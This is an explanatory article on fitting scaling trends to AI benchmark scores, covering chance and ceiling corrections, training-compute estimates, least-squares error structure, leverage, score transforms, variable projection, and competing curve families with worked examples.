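# Fitting scaling trends to benchmark scores: functional forms and their error structure

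## Benchmark scores, training compute and what a fitted curve is for

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for marking the answers. Developers and outside researchers use benchmarks to compare AI models, and models trained with more computation generally score higher. A scaling trend is a curve that plots benchmark score against training computation. Forecasters fit this curve to existing models, then extend it to estimate what a larger model would score.

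Cost is the main reason to bother. A developer cannot afford to repeat its largest training run with twenty different settings, so it trains small models, follows the trend and picks the settings that look best at the target size. Van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, add that a reliable curve would help safety teams anticipate the scale at which models acquire dangerous capabilities. Some forecasters also read the curve backwards. Many developers do not disclose how much computation they used. For those models Epoch AI, in *Estimation*, fits curves to other models whose computation it knows, and looks up the amount that matches the undisclosed model's scores. (Epoch AI is a nonprofit research institute that keeps public databases of AI models and benchmark results.)

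### Scores, floors and ceilings

In the simplest case, the score Q is the fraction of a benchmark's m questions that the model answers correctly. FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems, is scored this way. Under the rules in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, a model earns 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for a missing or wrong one, even if the solution is nearly correct. The main set has 295 problems, so one more correct answer raises Q by about a third of a percentage point.

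Most benchmarks do not use the whole range from 0 to 1. At the bottom there is often a chance floor: on a four-option multiple-choice test, random guessing gets about 25%, as *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) notes. Suppose a model knows the answers to a fraction p of the questions and guesses on the rest. Its expected score is then Q = p + (1 − p)Q_random, and solving for p gives the usual rescaling:

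$$Q' = \frac{Q - Q_{\text{random}}}{1 - Q_{\text{random}}}$$

A model that scores 55% on a four-option test has a chance-corrected score of Q' = (0.55 − 0.25)/(1 − 0.25) = 0.40. Random guessing gives a Q' of 0 on average, and a perfect score gives 1. This rescaling increases both the gaps between models and the noise in their scores by a third.

Real models don't quite fit the know-or-guess assumption, so it can help to measure the floor. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, trained ten tiny models and averaged their scores. The average was 0.53 on PIQA, which offers two answers per question and has a textbook floor of 0.50. It was 0.29 on ARC-Easy, a science test where nearly every question has four options. Using 0.25 as the floor there would give an almost untrained model a Q' of about 0.05.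 Models can also score below the floor. Mistral 7B, a small open model from 2023, got 14% on GPQA Diamond, a four-option test of graduate-level science, which makes its Q' about −0.15. Epoch AI, which ran that test, attributes such results to models misunderstanding the required answer format.

Benchmark scores have a ceiling below 100%, because answer keys contain mistakes and some questions are ambiguous. Even a perfect model would have lost many points on the first version of FrontierMath. In June 2026 Epoch AI released a second version, in which it corrected 123 problems in Tiers 1-3 (the main set) and removed 5 more. The first version had 300 problems in those tiers, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, so about 43% were faulty.

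Epoch AI corrects scores for guessing and for faulty problems before it combines benchmarks into its capability index. According to its *Included benchmarks*, it rescales scores so that guessing gives 0 and, where it knows the error rate, rescales them again so that the highest possible score is 1. For the first version of Tiers 1-3, the ceiling is 0.57, so a raw score of 0.40 becomes 0.40/0.57 = 0.70. From the raw score, the model would seem to have most of the benchmark left to solve. The correction assumes that models earn nothing on faulty problems, which is probably a little too strict, since they can still reach the expected answer to some problems that contain mistakes.

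Where nobody has audited the answer key, a forecaster can estimate the ceiling as part of the fit. Krajewski and colleagues did this and got 0.90 for PIQA, which is believable, and 0.51 for the question-answering benchmark WebQS, an estimate they consider unlikely to be right. All of their models were far from a perfect score on WebQS, and the data constrain the ceiling poorly when no model has come near it.

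### Training compute and the logarithmic axis

Training compute, C, is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is usually measured in FLOPs (floating-point operations), each of which is roughly one addition or multiplication.

Where the developer has published the model's size and the amount of text, anyone can estimate C with a short sum. A language model learns from text in small pieces called tokens, each a word or part of one. For every token the computer first runs the model forward to get a prediction. This takes about two operations per parameter (parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model): one multiplication and one addition. The computer then works backward through the model to find out how each parameter should change, which costs about twice as much again. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* goes through the count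 layer by layer. The total is six operations per parameter per token, so for N parameters and D training tokens

$$C \approx 6ND$$

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, so its estimated training compute is 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

A second method multiplies the number of chips by the training time, the peak speed of a chip and the fraction of that speed the chips actually reached. Epoch AI used both methods for Llama 2 70B, an earlier Meta model. The hardware method gives 7.7 × 10^23 FLOP, from about 1.72 million chip-hours at 40% of peak speed, and 6ND gives 8.4 × 10^23. The two estimates are within 10% of each other, but Meta had published the inputs. Estimates are much rougher for the many commercial models without published figures.

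Plots of scores against compute almost always use a logarithmic horizontal axis, x = log10 C, so one unit of x is a factor of ten in compute. Llama 2 70B is at about x = 23.9 and Llama 3.1 405B at about x = 25.6. Part of the reason for the log scale is legibility. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) collected 809 models in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, and the model at the 95th percentile of compute used 1,321 times as much as the one at the 5th. On a linear axis, nearly all of them would clump at the left edge.

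The other reason is that scores seem to rise by a similar amount each time compute is multiplied by the same factor. Among models released up to early 2025, Epoch AI found that GPQA Diamond scores were close to chance below 10^24 FLOP, then rose by around 12 percentage points for every tenfold increase. Going from 10^24 to 10^25 FLOP takes an extra 9 × 10^24 operations, and the next 12 points take ten times as many.

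### Why scores are harder to forecast than loss

Scaling trends first became popular for training loss rather than benchmark scores. Loss is the average penalty a model incurs for giving too little probability to the token that actually came next, and it falls along smooth curves as compute grows. Marin, an open project that builds language models, used the smaller models in its Delphi family to forecast the final loss of the largest, a run of 10^23 FLOP. According to Marin's description in FriendliAI's *About Delphi*, the forecast was accurate to within 0.2% and took 300 times less compute than the run itself.

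Benchmark scores from the same models follow a very different pattern. On GSM8K, a set of school-level maths word problems, van Adrichem and colleagues found that the Delphi models stay at the floor until 10^22 FLOP, while the 10^23 FLOP model gets 25.9%. Marin warns in its notes to one of the smaller models, *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, that below about 10^21 FLOP scores stay near chance even while the underlying probabilities improve smoothly. The marking rule explains much of this. If the probability a model assigns to the right answer rises from 1% to 20%, the loss falls, but the model still usually answers wrongly and the score barely changes.

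*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that as scale increases, performance improves steadily on some tasks, levels off on others and gets worse on others, even where the overall loss follows a smooth curve. Forecasting the loss is therefore not enough to forecast a particular ability.

### Controlled suites and published models

The points on a scaling plot come from one of two kinds of source, and the same curve means something different in each.

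In a controlled suite, one team trains a range of models with one recipe and changes little except the size. Delphi, for example, has twelve compute budgets from 3 × 10^18 to 10^23 FLOP, and every budget below the largest has three models that differ only in their random starting point. Krajewski and colleagues made 130 training runs with a single architecture and mostly a single mixture of web text, code and mathematics. When they replaced that mixture with C4, a collection of web pages, the models' scores on code and mathematics dropped to chance. So a curve fitted to a suite, however close the fit, applies to that suite's recipe.

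The alternative is to gather models that many developers have already published. Mertens and colleagues use 809 models that date from October 2022 to March 2025, with scores from MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, corrected for guessing. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) fit the upper edge of about 5,000 observations to show what score is attainable with a given amount of compute.

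Published models differ in data, architecture, fine-tuning and release date as well as in compute. DeepSeek released DeepSeek LLM 67B and DeepSeek-V2 four months apart and trained them with about 8 × 10^23 and 10^24 FLOP. They scored 21% and 42% on GPQA Diamond in Epoch AI's evaluations. Across the sample of Mertens and colleagues, compute explained 32% of the variation in scores, and 47% was specific to individual models.

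Scoring also differs between evaluators. Anthropic reported 65% on GPQA Diamond for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Epoch AI got an average of 55% over 16 runs. That ten-point gap is nearly as large as the gain Epoch AI associates with a tenfold increase in compute.

Suites are better data for estimating what a given recipe would score with ten times the compute, but they cover only small training runs. Mertens and colleagues estimate that GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model from early 2025, used 10^27.6 FLOP, about 40,000 times as much as the largest Delphi run. Only published models reach that scale. Their scores can be used to estimate what models with ten times the compute have typically scored, but that is a looser question because other things tend to change along with compute.

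### Curve, error and residual

Most fits start from the same simple picture. For model number i, with log-compute x_i,

$$Q_i = f(x_i) + \varepsilon_i$$

Here f is the true curve and ε_i is the error, the difference between the model's score and that curve. In a controlled suite, f is the average score the team would get if it repeated the run at that size many times. For published models f is less clearly defined, something like the average score of all the models that developers might have built with that much compute.

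Some of the error is noise, which varies from one repeat to the next. It comes from the random starting point of training, randomness in the model's answers, and which questions the benchmark happens to include. The rest of the error stays the same on every repeat. For example, an unusually good training set will lift a model above the curve every time.

The true curve f can't be observed, so neither can the errors. A forecaster has only a fitted curve and its residuals, the observed scores minus the fitted values. Suppose the fitted curve passes through 0.38 at x = 24, where DeepSeek-V2 scored 42%. The model's residual is +0.04. If the true curve passes through 0.35 there, the model's error is +0.07. Fitting pulls the curve towards the points, so residuals tend to be smaller than errors, and a forecaster who judges a curve by how closely it matches the data it was fitted to will be too optimistic.

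The optimism is most harmful outside the range of the data. Neighbouring points constrain the curve when it is used to interpolate between the smallest and largest fitted models, but forecasters usually want to extrapolate beyond the largest. Krajewski and colleagues fitted runs up to 6 × 10^21 FLOP and predicted scores for runs up to 6.7 times larger, less than one order of magnitude. *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025) reviewed 51 papers on scaling laws and found no consensus on how far such a curve can be extrapolated before it stops being accurate.

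Anyone who fits a curve has to settle three things, whether or not they write them down. (Often they don't: only 28 of those 51 papers describe how they did the fitting.)

The GPQA Diamond trend is 12 points per tenfold increase in training compute. Extended as a straight line from a score of 50%, it passes 100% after a little over four orders of magnitude. An S-shaped curve fitted to the same points would flatten out before then, but the two may be almost impossible to tell apart over the range of the data.

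Curves also differ in how many terms they add together. A straight line has two, a constant and a multiple of x. Adding a multiple of x² lets the curve bend, and each further term lets it follow the points more closely, including their noise.

The last choice is an assumption about the errors. Ordinary least squares, the standard method, picks the curve with the smallest sum of squared residuals and counts every point equally. This is sensible if the errors are independent and about the same size everywhere. That assumption is doubtful if one score rests on a few dozen questions and another on thousands, or if ten of the models are variants of the same one.

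## Fitting a weighted sum of terms by least squares

Ordinary least squares uses a single formula to fit a straight line, a parabola or any other curve that is a weighted sum of fixed functions of x. For K terms the model is

$$y = w_1 f_1(x) + w_2 f_2(x) + \dots + w_K f_K(x) + \varepsilon$$

where y is the score, or some function of the score, and ε is the error. The functions f_1 to f_K are called basis functions, and the forecaster chooses them before fitting. The weights w_1 to w_K are the unknowns. Choosing 1 and C^(−0.3), with a negative weight on C^(−0.3), gives a curve that climbs quickly and then levels off.

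Statisticians call this a linear model even when the curve bends, because "linear" refers to the parameters (here the weights) and not to x (Ding, 2024, *Linear Model and Extensions*). A quick check is to double every weight, which in a linear model doubles the height of the whole curve. An S-shaped curve with an unknown midpoint fails this check because doubling the midpoint shifts the curve sideways.

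### From squared residuals to weights

Suppose there are n models. Put the values of the basis functions in a table X with one row per model and one column per term, so that row i, column k holds f_k(x_i). Put the scores in a column y and the weights in a column w. The fitted values are then Xw, and the quantity to minimise is the sum of squared residuals:

$$S(w) = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(y_i - \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k f_k(x_i)\Big)^2$$

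S is a bowl-shaped function of the weights, so its slope is zero in every direction at the lowest point. Differentiating with respect to each weight w_j and setting the result to zero gives

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} f_j(x_i)\Big(y_i - \sum_{k=1}^{K} \hat w_k f_k(x_i)\Big) = 0$$

There is one such equation for each term, so K equations for K unknowns. These are the normal equations. In matrix form they are X'(y − Xŵ) = 0, where X' is X with its rows and columns swapped, and solving them gives

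$$\hat w = (X'X)^{-1}X'y$$

The equation for the constant term makes the residuals add up to zero. The equation for x removes any linear trend in them. So looking for a slope in the residuals of a fitted line is pointless, although they can still show a bend.

The algebra so far holds whatever the errors are like. It requires only that no column of X is a weighted sum of the others. If one is, infinitely many sets of weights fit the data equally well, and X'X has no inverse.

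Assumptions about the errors come in when the forecaster asks how far the weights could be from the truth. Replacing y with Xw + ε in the formula gives

$$\hat w = w + (X'X)^{-1}X'\varepsilon$$

so the fitted weights are the true ones plus a weighted sum of the errors. If the errors average zero at every x, the fitted weights are right on average. This is the assumption of a correct mean, and it fails whenever the true curve is not one that the chosen terms can produce.

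The spread of the weights needs two more assumptions: every error has the same variance s², and no two errors are correlated. Together they make the covariance matrix of the errors s² times the identity matrix, and most of the terms cancel:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(\hat w) = (X'X)^{-1}X'\,(s^2 I)\,X(X'X)^{-1} = s^2 (X'X)^{-1}$$

The diagonal entries are the variances of the weights. The other entries measure how the misses in two weights go together. Under the same three assumptions, the Gauss–Markov theorem guarantees that no other unbiased method that is linear in the scores has a smaller variance. (If the variances are unequal, weighted least squares can do better.)

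Apart from s, the covariance depends only on which models are in the table and which terms the forecaster chose. A developer planning a suite of small training runs can therefore work out how precise the trend will be before training any of them.

In practice s is also unknown and has to be estimated from the residuals. Ding shows that dividing the sum of squared residuals by n gives an estimate of s² that is too low on average, and that dividing by n − K corrects it. Fitting K weights to n models leaves the residuals with n − K degrees of freedom.

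None of this requires normally distributed errors, though normality matters for exact intervals from small samples. With normal errors, the fitted value minus the true one, divided by its estimated standard error, follows Student's t distribution with n − K degrees of freedom. With many models, the fitted value plus or minus 1.96 standard errors is a good approximate 95% interval even when the errors are not normal, as long as no single model strongly influences the fit.

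### Nine models and a straight line

This made-up example has nine models, evenly spaced from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP, on a benchmark where guessing scores zero. The errors have a standard deviation of s = 3 percentage points.

| x = log10 C | 21 | 21.5 | 22 | 22.5 | 23 | 23.5 | 24 | 24.5 | 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score (%) | 16 | 26 | 26 | 31 | 40 | 44 | 56 | 55 | 66 |
| Fitted line (%) | 16 | 22 | 28 | 34 | 40 | 46 | 52 | 58 | 64 |

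The sums are easiest with 1 and (x − 23) as the two terms, because 23 is the average of the x values and the off-diagonal entries of X'X are therefore zero. The diagonal entries are 9 (the number of models) and 15 (the sum of the squared distances from 23). The entries of X'y are the sum of the scores, 360, and the sum of each score times (x − 23), 180. The weights are 360/9 = 40 and 180/15 = 12, so the fitted line is 40 + 12(x − 23), or 12 points per tenfold increase in compute. The squared residuals add up to 62, so the estimate of s is √(62/7) ≈ 3.0, which happens to match the true value.

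The variance of the fitted line at any x follows from the covariance formula. It is s²/9 from the constant plus s²(x − 23)²/15 from the slope, so the standard error is

$$\mathrm{se}(x) = s\sqrt{\frac{1}{9} + \frac{(x-23)^2}{15}}$$

| x | Fitted line (%) | Standard error of the line | In points | Typical miss for one new model, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 | 40 | 0.33s | 1.0 | 3.2 |
| 25 | 64 | 0.61s | 1.8 | 3.5 |
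| 26 | 76 | 0.84s | 2.5 | 3.9 |
| 27 | 88 | 1.09s | 3.3 | 4.4 |

The standard error grows with distance from the middle of the data because that distance multiplies any error in the slope. One order of magnitude beyond the largest model, the standard error is two and a half times its value at the centre.

The last column is for predicting the score of one particular model, which is usually what a forecaster wants. The standard error covers only the average score of models trained with that much compute. An individual model also has its own error, which adds s² to the variance. More data shrinks the uncertainty about the line towards zero but does not reduce this error.

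With seven degrees of freedom, a 95% interval extends 2.36 standard errors each way instead of 1.96. At x = 26 the forecast is therefore 76%, plus or minus about 6 points for the line and about 9 points for a single new model. Both ranges assume that the true trend is straight, and adding terms to allow for a bend widens them considerably.

The range of compute matters as much as the number of models. If the same nine models were packed between x = 23 and x = 25, the sum of squared distances would fall from 15 to 3.75, and the standard error at x = 26 would rise from 0.84s to 1.09s, even though the largest model is the same. Low-compute runs make the slope estimate more precise, provided that the line holds there.

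### Leverage

Fitted values are weighted averages of the observed scores, although some of the weights can be negative. The weight that a model's own score has in its own fitted value is the model's leverage. For a straight line through the nine models it is

$$h_i = \frac{1}{9} + \frac{(x_i - 23)^2}{15}$$

which is the squared standard error at x_i with s² taken out. The middle model has a leverage of 0.11 and the two end models have 0.38 each. Leverages lie between 0 and 1 and always add up to K, which is 2 here.

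Residuals understate errors most where leverage is high. The largest model in the example scored 66% and the line passes through 64%, so its residual is 2 points. Ding proves that dividing a model's residual by 1 − h, where h is its leverage, gives the residual it would have had if it had been left out of the fit. Here h is 0.38, so the result is 2/0.62, or 3.2 points. This is a better guide to forecasting errors than the ordinary residual, because a forecaster has to fit the line without the model being predicted.

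The smallest and largest models also strongly affect the extrapolation. A model's weight in the forecast at x = 26 is 1/9 + 3(x_i − 23)/15. This is 0.51 for the largest model and −0.29 for the smallest, so a score that is high by chance on the smallest model lowers the forecast. A ten-point discrepancy on the largest model, like the one between Anthropic's and Epoch AI's scores for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, would move the forecast by about five points.

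Non-normal errors would also be hard to detect with only nine models. The end models have leverages as high as 0.38, so there is little reason to expect the errors to average out to something close to normal. The t interval is therefore only as reliable as the assumption that the individual errors are normal.

### Transforming the score

A straight line eventually passes 100%, so forecasters often transform the score first. The usual choice is the logit, log(Q/(1 − Q)), where log is the natural logarithm. If the true curve is the S-shaped

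$$Q = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w_1 + w_2 x)}}$$

then the logit of Q is exactly w_1 + w_2 x, which is linear in its weights, and the normal equations apply with the logits in the y column. Another transform is log(−log Q). It turns the curve Q = exp(−e^(w_1 + w_2 x)), in which the negative log of the score shrinks as a power of compute, into a straight line as well.

Fitting all three forms to the nine made-up scores and converting back to percentages gives these forecasts:

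| Form fitted as a straight line | x = 26 | x = 27 | x = 28 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 76% | 88% | 100% |
| Logit of score | 76% | 85% | 90% |
| Log of minus log score | 73% | 80% | 85% |

The three curves are within two points of one another between x = 21 and x = 25. With errors of 3 points, these data can't be used to choose between them. At x = 27 the curves differ by 8 points, more than twice the standard error that the straight-line fit gives there.

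A transform also changes which errors the fit minimises. Least squares on logits minimises squared errors in the logit. A one-point error in the score Q moves the logit by roughly 0.01/(Q(1 − Q)), which is 0.041 at a score of 44%, 0.074 at 16% and 0.51 at 98%. After squaring, an error on the smallest model in the example counts more than three times as much as an equal error in score on the model that scored 44%. A near-perfect score on an almost solved benchmark can dominate the fit.

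Extra emphasis on extreme scores is right if they are less noisy in exactly this proportion, but not if all scores are equally noisy. The logit is undefined for scores of exactly 0 or 1 and for chance-corrected scores below zero, like Mistral 7B's on GPQA Diamond. Leaving out models that score below chance would discard the unlucky results and keep the lucky ones.

Transforms also change estimates in practice. Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, fitted one formula for training loss to 217 published training runs from DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla study, once with the loss itself and once with its logarithm, which treats errors as proportional to the loss. Using the logarithm lowered the exponent for how fast the loss falls with more data from 0.459 to 0.443, and the exponent for how the best model size grows with compute from 0.567 to 0.557. Over four orders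 of magnitude of extrapolation, the choice of error model alone changes the recommended model size by about 9%.

### Formulas that are only partly linear

The loss formula in that comparison is

$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

with N parameters and D training tokens, as before. The formula matters for benchmarks because some forecasters predict the loss first and then the score from the loss. E is the loss that remains however large the model and the dataset become. A and B set the size of the penalties for having a small model and little data, and the exponents α and β set how fast those penalties shrink.

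The formula is linear in E, A and B once the exponents are fixed. With exponents of 0.34 and 0.28, for example, it is a weighted sum of 1, N^(−0.34) and D^(−0.28), and the normal equations give the weights directly. Taking logarithms does not make the formula linear, because the logarithm of a sum does not separate into parts.

Golub and Pereyra turned this observation into a method, variable projection, in 1973. Bärligea, Hochstaffl and Schreier (2024), in *A Generalized Variable Projection Algorithm for Least Squares Problems*, give the general version, which they use for measuring carbon dioxide from satellites. For the loss formula, the procedure of Czech and colleagues goes like this:

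1. Pick a trial pair of exponents, α and β.
2. Compute the columns 1, N^(−α) and D^(−β) for every training run.
3. Solve for E, A and B by linear least squares, and record the sum of squared residuals.
4. Repeat this over a grid of exponent pairs. Then start an ordinary optimiser from the best pair, letting it adjust only α and β and redoing step 3 after each adjustment.
5. Keep the exponents with the smallest sum of squares, together with their E, A and B.

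Searching over only the two exponents gives the same answer as a successful search over all five unknowns, and it is much easier. With 1,024 starting points, a two-dimensional grid can try 32 values of each exponent, while a five-dimensional grid can try only four values of each unknown. Bärligea and colleagues add that the smaller search may have fewer local minima, where an optimiser can get stuck short of the best fit.

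The two-unknown search is also better conditioned. The condition number is the ratio of the sum of squares' largest curvature to its smallest. When it is large, the optimiser is working in a long, nearly level valley and may stop too early. For simulated data without noise, Czech and colleagues calculated a condition number of about 3.5 × 10^11 for the five-unknown search and about 11 for the two-unknown one.

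They also ran each of several methods on 9,216 noisy simulated datasets. The worst error that variable projection made in the model-size exponent was 34%. A five-unknown search on the raw loss that started from a grid of points had a worst case of 74%. The original Chinchilla recipe, which works with the log of the loss, had 44%, and a five-unknown search from a single random starting point had 296%. Typical accuracy was about the same for all the methods that started from a grid. The gain is protection against the occasional disastrous fit, which counts for a lot when a developer runs a scaling study only once. (The comparison also included the popular shortcut of fitting parabolas to the loss, which has a bias of its own.)

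Variable projection also works for several datasets that share exponents but have their own weights. In one of the satellite problems, 16 measurements each have three weights but share two unknown gas concentrations, so variable projection reduces a search over 50 unknowns to a search over 2. A forecaster could fit several benchmarks this way if they seem to improve at a common rate.

Variable projection reliably finds the best A and B, but it adds no information about them. If very different values would fit nearly as well, the uncertainty about A and B is as large as it would be without the method. In the simulated problem, the two flattest directions of the five-unknown search lay almost entirely along A and B.

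### Terms the data cannot tell apart

The normal equations have no unique solution when one column of X is an exact weighted sum of the others. When a column is almost a weighted sum of the others, which is called near-collinearity, the solution is unique, but (X'X)^(−1) has very large entries and the weights have very large variances. In a fit with a constant and two other terms whose correlation across the models is r, the variance of each term's weight is 1/(1 − r²) times what it would be if the two terms were uncorrelated. At r = 0.99, this factor is about 50.

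Scaling studies run into this problem because of how developers choose their training runs. Since the Chinchilla study, a common rule has been to train on about 20 tokens per parameter, and many teams train a whole suite of models at one fixed ratio k. D is then always kN. If the two exponents happen to be equal, the loss formula becomes

$$L = \frac{A + Bk^{-\alpha}}{N^{\alpha}} + E$$

and A and B appear only in the combination ψ = A + Bk^(−α). With k = 20 and α = 0.3, the factor k^(−α) is 0.41. Raising A by 1 and lowering B by 2.46 changes none of the predictions at that ratio, so no quantity of such runs can separate the effect of a bigger model from the effect of more data.

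Real exponents are close but not equal; the Chinchilla study reported about 0.34 and 0.28. In *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation*, Kricheli, Reid and colleagues (2026) calculated how imprecise this makes the estimate of A by comparing its confidence interval in the full formula with the interval for ψ in the simplified one. For models with 5 to 77 million parameters, all trained at 20 tokens per parameter, the interval for A was around 10,000 times as wide. If such a study measured ψ to within 0.1%, its interval for A would be roughly ten times the size of A.

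That figure is a numerical calculation for one set of model sizes, with independent, normally distributed errors. The authors prove only that, as the gap between the exponents closes, the ratio of the two intervals grows at least in proportion to one over the gap. At the Chinchilla exponents, the proof guarantees a ratio of at least 0.16, which is too low to show that the intervals differ in width. The large figure comes from the calculation, in which the ratio grows much faster, as the cube of one over the gap.

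They also trained about 1,900 small models to see whether the problem spoils predictions. One design used 12 ratios between 1 and 5 tokens per parameter. The other crossed 10 model sizes with 12 dataset sizes, which gave a wide range of ratios. The narrow design fitted its own training runs more closely, explaining 98.5% of the variation in loss against 95.3% for the grid. But the grid predicted held-out models better, with a typical error of 0.156 against 0.237 for the narrow design, and it had the lower error in 97.3% of 1,500 paired comparisons. For ten times the compute on Wikipedia text, the narrow design implied making the model 2.3 times larger and the grid implied 4.8 times. The grid's estimate of E had hit its lower limit of zero, however, so its figure is not solid either.

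The 1,500 comparisons reuse the same training runs, so they are not independent tests. For one of the study's four formulas, the extra error came mostly from bias, not near-collinearity. The evidence is weaker outside this experiment. In ten public collections of training runs, Kricheli and colleagues found that subsets with widely spread ratios beat equally large subsets with narrowly spread ones only about half the time. The case against interpreting A and B from a single-ratio suite is strong, but it is still unclear whether spreading out the ratios improves forecasts for large models.

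Spreading out the ratios of tokens to parameters takes few extra resources if the developer plans for it. The paper recommends splitting the runs evenly between two ratios that are far apart, such as 20 and 400 tokens per parameter. In its simplified test of whether the data can separate A from B, 11 of 24 published designs passed. The original Chinchilla runs, with ratios from 0.04 to 341, passed comfortably. Most of the 13 designs that failed did so narrowly, and their data determined the split between A and B only weakly but still gave a usable overall fit.

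Plotting benchmark scores against compute C avoids the problem of separating the effects of parameters N and training tokens D. At a fixed ratio k of tokens to parameters, C = 6kN², so compute determines both N and D, and a curve in C alone loses no information. Llama 2 70B used about 29 tokens per parameter and Llama 3.1 405B about 39, close enough that a trend through models like them describes scaling up at roughly that ratio. The trend gives little information about spending the next tenfold increase in compute entirely on more data for a model of the same size, because the ratio barely varies among those models.

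## The curves used for scores and what each assumes

Once a forecaster has decided to plot scores against compute alone, the next decision is which family of curves, or functional form, to fit.

In the formulas below, x is log10 C and Q is the score as a fraction. Forms with a lower limit of zero need the chance-corrected score on benchmarks where guessing earns points.

### Straight lines and power laws

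The simplest form is a straight line in log compute:

$$Q = a + bx$$

The slope b is the gain per tenfold increase in compute, and a sets the height of the line. The line has no limits, so it drops below 0 at low compute and passes 1 at high compute. It can still be a decent local description, because the middle of an S-shaped curve is nearly straight. A line through the midpoint of the standard S-curve from 0 to 1, with the same slope as the curve at that point, stays within 0.05 of the curve while the curve is between 0.2 and 0.8.

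A straight line fits less well near the ends of the score range. The Delphi models' GSM8K scores stay at the floor over a wide range of scale before they rise, so a line through all of them would be too flat where scores are rising, the part that matters to a forecaster.

In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) derived a similar result from a simplified model of reinforcement learning, which trains with rewards for good answers instead of examples to imitate. They found that a straight line in log compute and an S-shaped curve are both good approximations over a limited range. They also fitted both curves to real training runs and compared the predictions with scores from later in training. The reliability of the predictions varied with the training data and the benchmark.

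A straight line adds the same number of points for every tenfold increase in compute. A power law in the error removes the same fraction of the removable error each time:

$$1 - Q = L_0 + A\,C^{-\alpha}$$

L_0 is the error that remains however much compute a developer uses, A sets the size of the removable error, and α sets how fast the removable error shrinks. With α = 0.3, each tenfold increase in compute halves the removable error. At high compute the score levels off at 1 − L_0. As compute approaches zero, the error grows without limit and the score falls below zero, so forecasters usually fit this form only above some compute threshold.

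The power law also gets steadily flatter from left to right, even on a logarithmic axis. It has no floor, and it can't curve upwards before it levels off. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (Caballero, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) used the derivatives of three common power-law variants to show that none can switch between rising and falling, or from curving up to curving down, on ordinary axes. Such a curve can't fit the full range of scores on a benchmark where small models score at chance and larger ones improve rapidly.

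Above the take-off, the power law can work well. In *Towards Reliable Scaling Laws for Tabular Foundation Models*, Hog, Mallik and colleagues (2026) studied models that make predictions from tables of data, such as medical or financial records. One of their measures was ROC AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). Fitting the power law to the best results up to 10^16 FLOP, they predicted 0.873 at 10^17 FLOP, and the best model they then trained got 0.877. They constrained L_0 to be positive, which keeps every forecast below 1.

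*Trajectory Soup* (2026) fits a power law with a fitted ceiling to a language model's average accuracy during mid-training, a stage between general training and final tuning. The curve, fitted to 17 saved versions of the model, gives 66.52% at the compute for 100 billion tokens and 66.92% at the compute for 600 billion, a gain of 0.4 points for six times the compute. The largest fitted version had seen 425 billion tokens, so the second figure extrapolates to only 1.4 times that amount.

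### S-shaped curves

A sigmoid has both a floor and a ceiling. Zhang and colleagues write it as

$$Q = y_0 + \frac{L}{1 + e^{-(a + \beta x)}}$$

The floor is y_0 and the ceiling is y_0 + L, which they don't allow to exceed 1. The curve is steepest at its midpoint, x = −a/β, where it gains Lβ/4 per order of magnitude of compute. It is symmetric about the midpoint, so it approaches the ceiling as gradually as it left the floor. When a sigmoid is fitted only to models below the midpoint, the lower half and the fitted ceiling therefore determine the upper half.

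Krajewski and colleagues use a form with only two constants:

$$-\log Q = \frac{A}{C^{\alpha}}$$

The log(−log Q) transform turns this curve into a straight line. Q approaches 0 at low compute and 1 at high compute. A shifts the curve left or right on the log axis, and α sets its steepness. A plain power law was rejected because scores on benchmarks such as ARC-Easy and HellaSwag, a sentence-completion test, curve upwards at first and flatten later.

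The curve is S-shaped on a log compute axis but not symmetric. It is steepest at Q = 1/e, or about 37%, where the score rises at a rate of 0.85α per order of magnitude of compute. With α = 0.3, going from 10% to 37% takes about 1.2 orders of magnitude, and going from 37% to 90% takes another 3.3. On a linear compute axis, the same curve stops bending upward at a score of about 1%, so it would barely look S-shaped.

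For scores near 1, −log Q is almost the same as 1 − Q, so the top of the curve is a power law in the error with L_0 = 0. This implies that a model with unlimited compute would get everything right. Krajewski and colleagues justify the zero limit by noting that a perfect score is possible in principle, whereas the loss on real text has a lower limit above zero. For benchmarks with faulty answer keys, they fit a ceiling, with mixed results on PIQA and WebQS. When the ratio of tokens to parameters varies, they replace the right-hand side with A/N^α + B/D^β.

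### Different forecasts from the same two points

Suppose a forecaster has observed scores of 10% at 10^23 FLOP and 20% at 10^24 FLOP on a benchmark where guessing scores 0%. Any functional form with two free parameters can pass exactly through both points, so the data give no reason to prefer one to another.

| Form | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Power law in error, with L_0 = 0 | 29% | 37% |
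| Straight line | 30% | 40% |
| Sigmoid from 0 to 40% | 30% | 36% |
| −log Q = A/C^α | 32% | 46% |
| Sigmoid from 0 to 100% | 36% | 56% |

The highest and lowest forecasts differ by 7 points at 10^25 FLOP and by 20 at 10^26. The score gained only 10 points in the last observed tenfold increase in compute. The two sigmoids differ only in their ceilings, which the data can't determine because the observed scores are far below them.

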